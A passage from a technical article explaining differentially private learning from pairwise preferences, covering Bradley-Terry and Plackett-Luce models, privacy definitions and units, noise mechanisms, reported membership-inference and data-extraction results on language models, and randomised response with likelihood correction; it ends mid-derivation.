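# Differentially private learning from pairwise preferences under the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

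## Preference models and differential privacy: what the rest needs

Differentially private preference learning turns people's choices between options into scores while limiting what those scores reveal about any one choice or any one person. Its models come from the statistics of paired comparison, with Bradley-Terry used for choices between two options and Plackett-Luce for longer lists. The privacy standard is differential privacy, a mathematical definition from 2006, which algorithms meet by adding randomness somewhere in the calculation. This randomness makes the results less accurate, so much of the research is about how much accuracy is lost and where to add the randomness to lose the least.

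Cai, Chakraborty and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a survey in which 98 students compared pairs drawn from four extreme statements about immigrants. A student might well want to hide their answers from a classmate or future employer. Even if the organisers publish only one score per statement, someone who already knows most of the answers may be able to work out the rest, because the scores are computed from the answers.

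Companies that train language models collect the same kind of data on a much larger scale. People compare two responses to a prompt, and the developer fits a reward model (a function that scores responses) to their choices, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. In this setting the prompt can be more sensitive than the answer. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who mentions a diagnosis of early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. Even without a name, the record contains enough detail to identify someone.

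### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives each of m items a score, a real number θ_i, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(i beats j) = e^(θ_i) / (e^(θ_i) + e^(θ_j)) = σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Items with equal scores each win half the time. An item that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. The quantity e^(θ_i) is often called the "strength" of item i, and the odds that i beats j are the ratio of their strengths. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had published it in the late 1920s. Some authors add Luce's name, since he derived the model from an axiom about choice in 1959, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts.

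A fixed list of items suits a survey with four statements but not language-model training, where nearly every response is new. Options there are usually described by features instead. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023), a known function φ maps a prompt s and a response a to d numbers. One way to build φ is to remove the last layer of a pre-trained language model. The reward is φ(s,a)·θ, a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights θ. If x is the features of the first response minus those of the second, the first response wins with probability σ(x·θ). The fixed-list model is the special case in which item i has a feature vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Developers of large reward models replace the weighted sum with a neural network but still apply σ to the difference in rewards.

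The Bradley–Terry model is a strong simplification. With m items there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, each with its own probability of a win, and the model describes them all with m−1 free parameters. For four statements, it describes six probabilities with three parameters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point to rock-paper-scissors as the obvious failure, because no set of scores can reproduce a preference that runs in a circle.

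Only m−1 numbers are needed, not m, because adding the same constant to every score changes no gap between scores, and so no probability. Data cannot distinguish the original scores from the shifted ones, so analysts have to fix the level by convention. Here the scores sum to zero; another common choice sets one reference item's score to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, proved that, in large samples, the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores among linear constraints of this kind. If the reference item has few comparisons, for example, its uncertainty carries over to the estimated scores of all the other items.

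In the model with features, Chowdhury and colleagues again require the entries of θ to sum to zero, and they bound the length of θ by B. This model has its own version of the problem, because anything that raises the reward of both responses to a prompt by the same amount cancels out of x, so the comparisons carry no information about it.

### Fitting the scores

The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed answers were most probable. Let W_ij be the number of times i beat j, and N_ij = W_ij + W_ji the number of times anyone compared them. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives a loss to minimise:

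L(θ) = −Σ W_ij log σ(θ_i − θ_j), summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j.

The derivative of −log σ(z) is σ(z) − 1. Applying this to every term that contains θ_i, and collecting the wins and losses of i against each opponent, gives

∂L/∂θ_i = Σ_j [ N_ij σ(θ_i − θ_j) − W_ij ].

The gradient for an item is its predicted number of wins minus its actual number of wins. At the minimum, the two are equal for every item, so for a fixed set of comparisons, the fit depends on the answers only through each item's total number of wins. The gradient has the same form for options with features. Each comparison contributes (σ(x·θ) − y)x, where y = 1 if the first response wins and y = 0 otherwise.

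The loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards (or stays flat) in every direction and has no false minima. To check this, take the second derivative of L along an arbitrary direction v:

Σ N_ij σ(θ_i − θ_j) σ(θ_j − θ_i) (v_i − v_j)², summed over pairs i < j.

Every factor is zero or positive, so the sum is never negative. It is zero only if v_i = v_j for every pair that someone compared. If a chain of comparisons links all the items, the only flat direction is the uniform shift, which the sum-to-zero rule removes. With features, the same calculation gives Σ σ(x·θ)(1 − σ(x·θ))(x·v)², which is also never negative.

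This small example has 17 answers about three items. Each entry shows how often the item on the left beat the item at the top.

| | A | B | C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |

A beat B by 4 to 2, or odds of 2 to 1, which suggests a score gap of log 2 ≈ 0.693 (logarithms here are natural). B beat C by the same margin, which suggests the same gap. A should then lead C by 2 log 2 = log 4, or odds of 4 to 1, and A did beat C by 4 to 1. The scores that sum to zero are θ_A = 0.693, θ_B = 0 and θ_C = −0.693, corresponding to strengths 2, 1 and ½.

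The gradient confirms it. The predicted number of wins for A is 6 × ⅔ + 5 × ⅘ = 8, for B it is 6 × ⅓ + 6 × ⅔ = 6, and for C it is 6 × ⅓ + 5 × ⅕ = 3. All three match the table. (The table is tidy on purpose. Real pairs usually disagree a little about the gaps, and a computer then searches for the compromise that balances the totals.)

A convex loss may have no finite minimum. If an item wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without bound. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, by Butler and Whelan, analyses such cases, in which the fitted probability of a win reaches 0 or 1. Ford showed in 1957 that a unique finite fit exists exactly when, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Adding a quadratic penalty on the scores guarantees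 a finite fit for any data.

### Longer lists: the Plackett-Luce model

Sometimes people rank several options at once. The Plackett-Luce model builds the ranking from the top. Someone picks a first choice with probability proportional to strength, then a second from the options left, and so on. For K options in the order i_1, i_2, …, i_K:

P(i_1 ≻ i_2 ≻ … ≻ i_K) = Π_{j=1}^{K−1} e^(θ_{i_j}) / (e^(θ_{i_j}) + … + e^(θ_{i_K})).

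For the scores in the table above, doubling the strengths gives 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and doesn't change the probabilities because a common factor cancels. The order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%. The reverse order, C, B, A, has probability 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21, just under 5%. A comes above B in three of the six possible orders, with probabilities 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21, which add up to 2/3. This matches the Bradley-Terry probability for A against B. The agreement is general, because adding or removing other options doesn't change the relative odds of two options. This property is known as Luce's choice axiom, and Fang and colleagues call it the model's defining property.

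Critics attack the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option leaves the relative odds of the existing options unchanged. Suppose a commuter takes the car or a red bus with equal probability, and a company adds a blue bus that differs only in color. With equal scores for all three, the probability of taking a bus rises from one half to two thirds, though the new bus should hardly change how often the commuter drives.

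Both models treat answers as random. Equivalently, a person adds an independent random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each item's score and ranks the items by their totals. This randomness describes how people choose, but it doesn't protect their privacy once their answers are in a database, so differentially private methods add further noise.

### How a published score gives away an answer

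In the 17 answers above, one respondent preferred C to A. If that person had chosen A instead, A would have beaten C by 5 to 0, and the win totals for A, B and C would have been 9, 6 and 2. The new fit has strengths 3, 1 and ⅓, so the predicted wins for A are 6 × ¾ + 5 × 9/10 = 9, which matches A's total.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Fitted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
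| The respondent chose C | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 80% |
| The respondent chose A | 1.099 | 0 | −1.099 | 90% |

Anyone who knows the other 16 answers can work out the seventeenth from the published score. A larger survey reduces the effect of each answer on the score but doesn't eliminate it. With a hundred times as many answers in the same proportions, changing one answer moves the score of A by about 0.0034, so someone who knows all the others can still work out the remaining answer from a score printed to three decimals.

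Successive publications can reveal one person's data even to someone who doesn't know everyone else's. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for 25 employees, hires one more person, and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can subtract the old salary total from the new one to get the newcomer's salary, $630,000, without knowing any colleague's pay. Scores published before and after one more person joins a survey can be compared in a similar way.

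### Differential privacy

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one protected unit. That unit might be one answer, one whole record or everything a person contributed, and the choice changes what the guarantee means. For now, take it to be one answer that flips. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

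Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

D and D′ are interchangeable, so the inequality holds in both directions. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit does not satisfy it for any finite ε, because the fit produces 0.693 with probability 1 on one dataset and probability 0 on the other.

When δ = 0, suppose an observer has some prior odds on whether a respondent chose A or C. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies those odds by the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two datasets, and the definition keeps that ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The blog *Ted is writing things* explains this in betting terms, with ε as the upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after seeing the output to the odds before.

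| ε | Most the odds can grow (e^ε) | A belief of 50% can rise to | A belief of 10% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73% | 23% |
| 2.5 | 12.18 times | 92% | 58% |

At ε = 0.1, the output provides almost no evidence about any one answer. At ε = 2.5, it could, in the worst case, raise the probability an observer assigns to a guess about one answer from 10% to over 50%. These are upper limits, and a typical output may change beliefs much less. The limits hold even if the observer has unlimited computing power, knows every other answer, and knows exactly how the algorithm works.

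The extra term δ permits a small failure of the ε guarantee. Cho and Sun describe it as the ε guarantee holding with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a good working picture, although Fioretto and colleagues note that this is not exactly equivalent to the definition. With N respondents, practitioners choose δ far below 1/N, because δ = 1/N allows a program that exposes someone every time it runs. Suppose the program picks one respondent at random and publishes that person's answer in full. Changing one answer alters the probability of any output by at most 1/N, so the program meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N.

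Differential privacy limits only what someone can learn because a particular answer was in the data. It still allows learning about people in general. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that Rick smokes may raise his premium, which harms him, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without his data. Likewise, if the student survey showed overwhelming support for one statement, an observer could make a decent guess about the view of any student at the university, including those who never answered.

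### Sensitivity and noise

In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), Dwork, McSherry and colleagues set the amount of noise according to the sensitivity of a calculation f, which is the most its result can change when one protected unit changes. For a result with several coordinates, there are two common ways to measure the change. Δ₁ uses the sum of the absolute changes, and Δ₂ uses the Euclidean length. For example, flipping one answer moves a win from one item to another, so the win totals have Δ₁ = 2 and Δ₂ = √2, however many items there are.

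The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to each coordinate of f(D), with density proportional to e^(−|z|/b) and scale b = Δ₁/ε. The density of an output t is therefore proportional to e^(−‖t − f(D)‖₁/b), where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Switching from D to D′ moves the centre by at most Δ₁ in this norm, so by the triangle inequality the density changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ₁/b) = e^ε, which proves that the mechanism is ε-differentially private.

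At ε = 1, each win total receives noise of scale 2, a standard deviation of about 2.8. This noise can easily change the ranking when the totals are 8, 6 and 3. It hardly affects totals of 800, 600 and 300, because the amount of noise depends on sensitivity and ε, not on the size of the survey.

The Gaussian mechanism uses normally distributed noise and Δ₂ instead. For ε up to 1, a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ₂/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy; for larger ε, Balle and Wang give an exact formula. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the win totals would need a standard deviation of about 6.9, which is more than with Laplace noise. Gaussian noise can be smaller when one person's data can shift many coordinates at once. If each of 1,000 coordinates can move by 1, then Δ₁ is 1,000 while Δ₂ is only about 32. Laplace noise then has a standard deviation of roughly 1,400 per coordinate, and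 Gaussian noise roughly 150. Models with many features are closer to this case.

Neither mechanism can be applied directly to unrestricted maximum-likelihood scores because, as noted earlier, the gaps between them can be infinite. If A beats B by 2 to 1, the fitted gap is log 2. If one answer flips and A wins all three, the gap has no finite value. The fit therefore has unlimited sensitivity, and no finite amount of noise can hide the change. Penalizing the scores or bounding the length of the score vector makes the sensitivity finite.

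### Combining private results, and whom to trust

Under the composition rule, the privacy losses of separate releases add. If two releases use the same answers with fresh noise, and one is ε₁-private and the other ε₂-private, the probability ratio for the pair is the product of the two separate ratios. That product is at most e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the pair is (ε₁ + ε₂)-private. The values of δ also add. Publishing the student scores in March and again in April, each time at ε = 1, gives a total of ε = 2 and lets an observer's odds grow by a factor of up to e² ≈ 7.4.

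Calculations on a private output, by contrast, do not weaken the privacy guarantee. If g is any function that does not use the raw answers again, then g(M(D)) lands in a set S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outputs that g maps into S, and the original inequality already applies to that set. Because of this property, called post-processing, the survey's organisers can sort noisy scores into a ranking, round them or recentre them to sum to zero under the same guarantee.

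Who adds the noise also matters. In the central setting, a trusted party holds the raw answers and randomises only what it releases, as when the survey office adds noise once to the totals. In the local setting, each person randomises their own answer before anyone collects it, perhaps on their phone, usually by a coin-flipping rule called randomised response. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the central setting needs the least noise but requires trust that many data collectors do not deserve.

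Local privacy can require much more noise than central privacy. To count how many of 10,000 people chose A at ε = 1, a central office can add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. With randomised response, the privacy noise in the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 96. Local privacy is the stronger guarantee. Anything computed from already randomised answers is post-processing, so a locally private fit is also centrally private.

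An analyst who fits a preference model can add noise to the answers, the objective (the loss that the fit minimises), the gradients at each training step, the win counts, or the final scores. A developer training a language model must also choose whether to add noise when fitting the reward model, when training the language model with it, or at both stages. Cho and Sun add noise only when fitting the reward model and treat everything afterwards as post-processing.

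## Which data the guarantee protects: an answer, a comparison, a record or a person

The definition of differential privacy compares two neighbouring datasets, and so far neighbours have differed in one flipped answer. They can also be defined to differ in a larger unit of data, and a value of ε is meaningful only when the protected unit is stated. The same program can have a small ε for one unit and no finite ε for another.

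Suppose a clinic's chatbot can reply in three styles: brief (A), detailed (B) and cautious (C). Patients type a question, see two replies in different styles and choose the one they prefer.

| Row | Person | Prompt | Styles shown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Can I drive after a cortisone injection? | A and B | B |
| 2 | Ana | My hands have started to shake. Should I worry? | B and C | C |
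| 3 | Ana | Does my Parkinson's drug cause insomnia? | A and C | C |
| 4 | Ben | How long does a sprained ankle take to heal? | A and B | A |
| 5 | Cleo | Is it safe to fly in the eighth month? | B and C | B |

The clinic applies randomised response with ε = 1 to each choice, which leaves it unchanged with probability 73%, and then publishes the table without the names. The guarantee is ε = 1 for any single choice and, by the composition rule, ε = 3 for Ana's three choices together. The prompts have no guarantee, because the published table contains them word for word. Publishing only a reward model fitted to the randomised choices would not protect them either, since the features of the prompts would still enter the fit without noise.

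### Four kinds of neighbour

| Protected unit | Neighbouring datasets differ in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer (label privacy) | One entry in the last column | In row 2, Ana chooses B instead of C |
| Comparison | One comparison, including which pair it involved | Row 2 becomes a choice of A over B |
| Record | One prompt with its two replies and the choice | Row 2 becomes a question about hay fever, with new replies |
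| Person | Everything from one person | Rows 1, 2 and 3 all change |

The comparison-level definition suits fixed lists of items, where there are no prompts to protect. Cai and colleagues allow at most one comparison per pair of items, so the data form a graph with items as points and comparisons as edges (hence "edge privacy"). Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one comparison, which may have a different winner or involve a different pair. Neighbouring datasets contain the same number of comparisons, so the guarantee doesn't hide that number.

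Hiding the pair matters when the pair itself reveals private information, for example if an app asks people to compare films they have recently watched. Hiding it can also require more noise. Flipping an answer changes the gradient of the loss by 1 in two coordinates, so Δ₁ = 2. Replacing a comparison removes one term from the gradient and adds another, each with an ℓ₁ norm of up to 2, so Δ₁ can approach 4. For the win totals, Δ₁ is 2 in both cases.

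Person-level privacy also requires deciding which columns may change. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) defines one version that covers everything a person contributed and another that covers only the person's answers. Under the narrower version, Ana's three answers could change in seven ways, from flipping one to flipping all three, while her prompts stay public. Cai and colleagues define person-level privacy to cover all k of a person's comparisons. They think the right unit depends on the setting: a census might protect a person or a household, and a business might protect a single transaction.

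A guarantee for a whole record also covers the answer inside it, because two datasets that differ in one answer differ in one record. An algorithm with record-level ε = 1 therefore also has label privacy with ε = 1. Label privacy does not imply record-level privacy, as the clinic's published table shows.

### Is the prompt private?

Chowdhury and colleagues protect only the annotator's answer. In the training they consider, the prompts come from an existing public dataset and a language model writes the responses, so the annotator adds only a judgement. They call standard differential privacy "overkill" when only the answers are sensitive.

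*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case with a dataset that OpenAI used for summarisation. Each prompt is a public Reddit post, a model writes candidate summaries, and an annotator picks one. Adding noise to hide the post would make the trained model worse without protecting anybody. But the annotator's choice can be sensitive. On a political prompt, it may expose the annotator's beliefs, which Jiang and colleagues say could lead to harassment or employment discrimination. Zhang and colleagues give the example of investment advisers whose ratings of a model's recommendations may reveal their own strategies and appetite for risk.

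Label privacy limits what an observer can learn about which response won, even if the observer already knows the prompt and both responses. Since the label is binary, randomised response can protect it with δ = 0.

Cho and Sun accept that label privacy suits the annotator, but in their setting the person at risk is the user who wrote the prompt. In their example of the engineer with Parkinson's disease, the chatbot's reply also repeats the diagnosis and names the current drug. Flipping the annotator's answer hides none of this, so they protect the whole record.

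The two sides disagree about where the data come from, and each can be right about a different dataset. Label privacy is well suited to data from paid annotators who compare summaries of Reddit posts, but not to the clinic's data, because the patients wrote the prompts themselves. Pre-collected data can also be private, as last month's private chat logs are. If a developer trains on such logs and reports only a label-privacy ε, that guarantee doesn't cover the text of the chats, which is probably the most sensitive part of the data.

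Even record-level privacy may not be enough for Ana. She asked about her shaking hands in one row and her Parkinson's drug in another, and protecting each row separately may do little to limit what the two reveal together.

### One person, many answers

*Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2024) uses a survey in which 60 people compared ten cars, which make 45 pairs. Suppose two people have opposite answers to all 45 questions and report each one through randomised response at ε = 1. Each reported answer can be up to e times as probable from one person as from the other, so a full set of 45 can be up to e^45, or about 3.5 × 10^19, times as probable. Basic composition therefore guarantees each person only ε = 45 in total. This bound is exact, because the ratio reaches e^45 when randomisation leaves all of a person's answers unchanged.

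That happens less than once in a million tries, but a typical outcome isn't very private either. On average, about 33 answers stay the same and 12 flip. Such an outcome is e^(33−12) = e^21, or roughly a billion, times as likely under the true set of answers as under its opposite. Allowing a small failure term helps little, since the exact total is still about 42 with δ = 0.00001.

An observer may only want to know whether a person prefers SUVs or sedans. Five of the cars are SUVs and five are sedans, so 25 of the 45 pairs compare an SUV with a sedan. About 18 of those 25 reported answers will favour the SUV if the person always prefers SUVs, and about 7 will if the person always prefers sedans. The observer can therefore easily infer the person's taste, even though each answer has its own guarantee of ε = 1.

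The same arithmetic applies when a central office adds the noise. If an algorithm is ε-private for single records, it is kε-private for a person with k records, because changing those records one at a time multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε at each step. Privacy loss also adds up over repeated use, as with the student scores published twice. Three passes over the 45 answers, each with fresh randomised response at ε = 1 per answer, bring the person's total ε to 135.

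If a person gives k answers, randomised response can guarantee them a total of ε only by limiting each answer to ε/k. With 45 answers and a total of 1, each answer stays unchanged with probability 50.6%, barely better than a coin toss. One experiment by Zhang and colleagues uses 1,800 people with 50 answers each. Even at a total of ε = 8, which is already a weak guarantee, randomised response would keep each of those answers with probability 54%. They conclude that randomised response is a poor fit for person-level privacy when people answer many questions, and add noise to gradients instead.

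This is a problem for schemes with personal budgets. Xu and colleagues let each person choose a privacy level ε_l, apply it separately to every answer, and then correct the resulting bias. In a supplement, they show that S answers from one person give a total privacy loss of up to S·ε_l, so a person-level guarantee of ε requires S·ε_l ≤ ε. Their car experiment uses levels between 0.2 and 3, so the totals over 45 answers run from 9 to 135. Even at the strictest level, an observer's odds could grow by a factor of up to e^9, about 8,100. In one of their simulations, each person compares about half of the 435 possible pairs of 30 items at a level between 1 and 5, so the totals are roughly 217 or more.

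People therefore can't tell from a per-answer setting alone how much privacy they are getting. If two people both choose ε_l = 0.5, and one answers 10 questions while the other answers 100, their totals are 5 and 50. Asking each person for a total and dividing it by the number of questions would be more honest. The scheme also reveals which pairs a person answered and the level they chose, since that level sets the scale of the values the platform releases. Someone who picks a very strict level might stand out for that reason alone.

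### What attackers have recovered

A membership-inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested such attacks on language models trained on preferences in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the two-stage method described earlier, with a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

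The attacker divides each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. The attack score for a whole record is the preferred response's ratio minus the rejected response's ratio, and a high score suggests that the record was in the training data. The results below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random one outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5.

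| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The Stack Exchange data contain answers to users' questions, and the answer with more votes counts as the preferred one. The IMDB task is easier because the preferred text is the more positive film review. Mistral-7B could pick the preferred review over 90% of the time after seeing a fifth of the data once. Feng and colleagues suggest that the attack has less to detect when a model generalises this quickly.

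The PPO figures are close to what guessing would give, and on Stack Exchange the PPO version of Mistral-7B also earned a higher average reward than the DPO version. However, the attack targeted only the final language model, while the reward model behind PPO trained directly on the preference pairs. A developer who also releases the reward model therefore can't rely much on these figures. The attacker also needs a suitable reference model and the complete record, including which response won, so the experiment tests whether someone can detect a known record, not whether they can discover a hidden answer.

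A record-level guarantee would put a ceiling on these numbers. Let a be the average chance that a training record scores higher than an outside record, with both drawn at random from the same pool. Swapping the two records produces a neighbouring dataset, in which the record that used to be inside now scores higher with probability 1 − a (ignoring ties). With δ = 0, the definition gives a ≤ e^ε(1 − a), and so

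a ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, no membership attack can have an average AUROC above 0.73, and an AUROC of 0.93 is possible only if ε is at least about 2.6. Label privacy does not limit the AUROC of these attacks, even at ε = 0, because its neighbouring datasets all contain the same prompts and responses.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied open models whose developers publish the training data, but their prompts didn't require any of those records. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the standard opening of a conversation, up to the marker that begins a user's turn, and the model wrote both a question and an answer. They generated a million such texts and searched the model's supervised fine-tuning data (examples of prompts with good answers) for the closest match to each one.

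One model output reproduced an arithmetic question from the training data with the same numbers and solution, but with different wrong options. Comparing the two texts character by character gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual 0.9 threshold for memorised text, while comparing their meaning with a neural network gave 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least nine tenths of the data that an attacker can extract.

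They also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning, some word for word, from a model called Open-Reasoner-Zero. This surprised them because this training rewards good answers and doesn't directly reward repeating the question. Some training questions became about a million times more probable after training.

These results support the worry about prompts, but the tenfold figure does not directly measure privacy risk. Barbero and colleagues tested whether extracted data could help train another model, so they counted a close variant of a question as a success. A medical prompt reproduced with a different diagnosis might be just as useful for training and reveal nothing true about the patient. Their searches also covered supervised and reinforcement-learning data, much of it mathematics, but not the 378,000 preference examples that OLMo 2's developers used in a separate DPO stage.

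## Randomising each answer and correcting the likelihood

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965, about forty years before differential privacy, to get honest answers to awkward survey questions. In the version that preference learning uses, the respondent's phone sends the true answer with probability σ(ε) = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise.

| True answer | Phone sends A | Phone sends B |
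|---|---|---|
| A | e^ε/(1 + e^ε) | 1/(1 + e^ε) |
| B | 1/(1 + e^ε) | e^ε/(1 + e^ε) |

The two entries in each column differ by a factor of e^ε. Changing the true answer therefore changes the probability of either report by at most that factor, so the mechanism is ε-private.

The proof extends to N answers. The phones randomise independently, so the probability of a list of reports is a product of N factors. If two datasets differ in one answer, the other N − 1 factors cancel in the ratio of the list's probabilities under the two datasets, and the remaining ratio is at most e^ε. Summing over lists preserves the inequality, so it holds for every set of outputs, with δ = 0. The guarantee also covers any scores fitted to the reports, because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

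No rule that treats A and B alike can send the true answer more often at the same ε. If the phone sends the true answer with probability p, the ratio in each column is p/(1 − p), which is at most e^ε only if p is at most σ(ε).

There is another way to describe the same procedure. With probability 2/(1 + e^ε), the phone throws the true answer away and sends the result of a fair coin toss. Otherwise it sends the truth. Half of the coin tosses match the truth by luck, so the table above doesn't change. The share of answers that escape replacement is

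r = 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε) = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

| ε | Phone sends the truth | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.245 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.762 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.905 | 0.819 |

### What the flips do to an ordinary fit

If A truly beats B with probability P, the reports favour A with probability

Q = rP + (1 − r)/2.

Randomising the answers pulls every win rate towards one half. Suppose A wins 80% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of log 4 ≈ 1.39. At ε = 1, A wins only 64% of the reported comparisons. An analyst who treats the reports as real answers will estimate a gap of 0.57, less than half of the true one, and the estimate will converge to that value as more answers are collected.

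Statisticians call this kind of shrinkage attenuation bias. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the log-odds of the reports are at most σ(ε) times the true log-odds. The ratio is usually lower than that limit. At ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and the ratio in this example is 41%. The largest gaps shrink the most. Since the probability that a report ranks a given item first in a pair is never above σ(ε), the naive estimate of the pair's gap can't converge to a value above ε, even if the true gap is 5 or 10.

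With three or more items, the reports also stop following the Bradley-Terry model. Xu and colleagues show this with three items whose neighbouring scores differ by log 2, and a flip probability of 1/3 (ε = log 2, so r = 1/3). The higher item's true win rate is 2/3 against its neighbour and 4/5 in the outer pair. Randomisation lowers these rates to 5/9 and 3/5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds along a chain multiply, so odds of 5 to 4 for each step would give 25 to 16 for the outer pair. The reported odds for that pair are 3 to 2, or 24 to 16, so no set of scores fits all three pairs.

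The mismatch in this example is small. Scores that fit the neighbouring pairs exactly would predict 61% for the outer pair instead of 60%, and an analyst would need a very large survey to notice the difference. The shrinkage matters much more. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the naive fit puts neighbouring items 0.21 apart, when the true gap is 0.69.

A naive fit can still get the order right if people compare every pair equally often, because a higher true win rate always means a higher reported one, so the expected win totals stay in the same order. With uneven comparisons, the order can be wrong however much data there is. Suppose A beats C 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. Nobody compares B with C directly, but B beats D 80% of the time and D beats C 80% of the time, so B should lead C by odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. A is therefore slightly better than B. At ε =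 1, the reported odds for A against C fall to 2.42, and those for each of the 80% pairs fall to 1.77. Multiplying the odds for the two 80% pairs gives B a lead over C of 3.12 to 1, so the naive fit ranks B above A.

### Fitting the probabilities of the flipped answers

The analyst knows exactly how often the phones flip answers, so one natural repair is to put the flips into the model. With u = x·θ for the modelled score gap, the probability that a report favours the first response is

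p̃ = rσ(u) + (1 − r)/2,

and the analyst chooses θ to make the reports as probable as possible. For the pair in which A wins 80% of the time, this means finding the gap at which p̃ equals 64%. That gap is 1.39, the right answer.

This likelihood is correct, but its loss isn't always convex. For a report that favours the first response, −log p̃ equals log(1 + e^(−u)) − log(1 + e^(−u−ε)) plus a constant. Differentiating twice gives a curvature of

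σ′(u) − σ′(u + ε), where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)).

The function σ′ peaks at 0 and falls off equally on both sides, so the curvature is positive only if u is closer to 0 than u + ε is, which means u > −ε/2. For a report that favours the second response, the condition is u < ε/2. The curvature is therefore positive for both reports only when the gap u is between −ε/2 and ε/2.

However unlikely the model makes an answer, the report could always be the result of a flip, so at ε = 1 the loss on a single report can't exceed log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. The loss therefore levels off towards a maximum as the report becomes more surprising, so its curve can't keep bending upwards.

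Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error guarantee for this estimator, but their theorem requires ε > 2GB, where G bounds the length of the features and B the length of θ. Their proof requires ε to exceed twice the largest possible |x·θ|, which makes the loss convex for every allowed θ. If each response has features of length up to G, the difference x between two responses' features can have length up to 2G, so the condition that guarantees convexity becomes ε > 4GB. Either condition rules out strong privacy. For example, if |x·θ| can reach 1.39, ε must exceed 2.77.

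The threshold comes from this method of proof, and the estimator doesn't need it. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, fit the same likelihood and prove a guarantee for every ε > 0. They bound the error of the fitted rewards with concentration inequalities for random sums, which doesn't require a convex loss. In their bound, randomisation reduces the effective number of answers from N to r²N, so 1,000 answers at ε = 1 count as about 214. But they assume the analyst finds the best possible fit, and an ordinary search may stop at a false minimum instead, since a non-convex loss can have them.

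### The corrected loss and the debiased answer

Chowdhury and colleagues' own solution is a different loss. Let ℓ(y) = log(1 + e^u) − yu, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for an answer y, where y = 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. For a reported answer ỹ, they use

ℓ̂ = σ(ε) ℓ(ỹ) − (1 − σ(ε)) ℓ(1 − ỹ).

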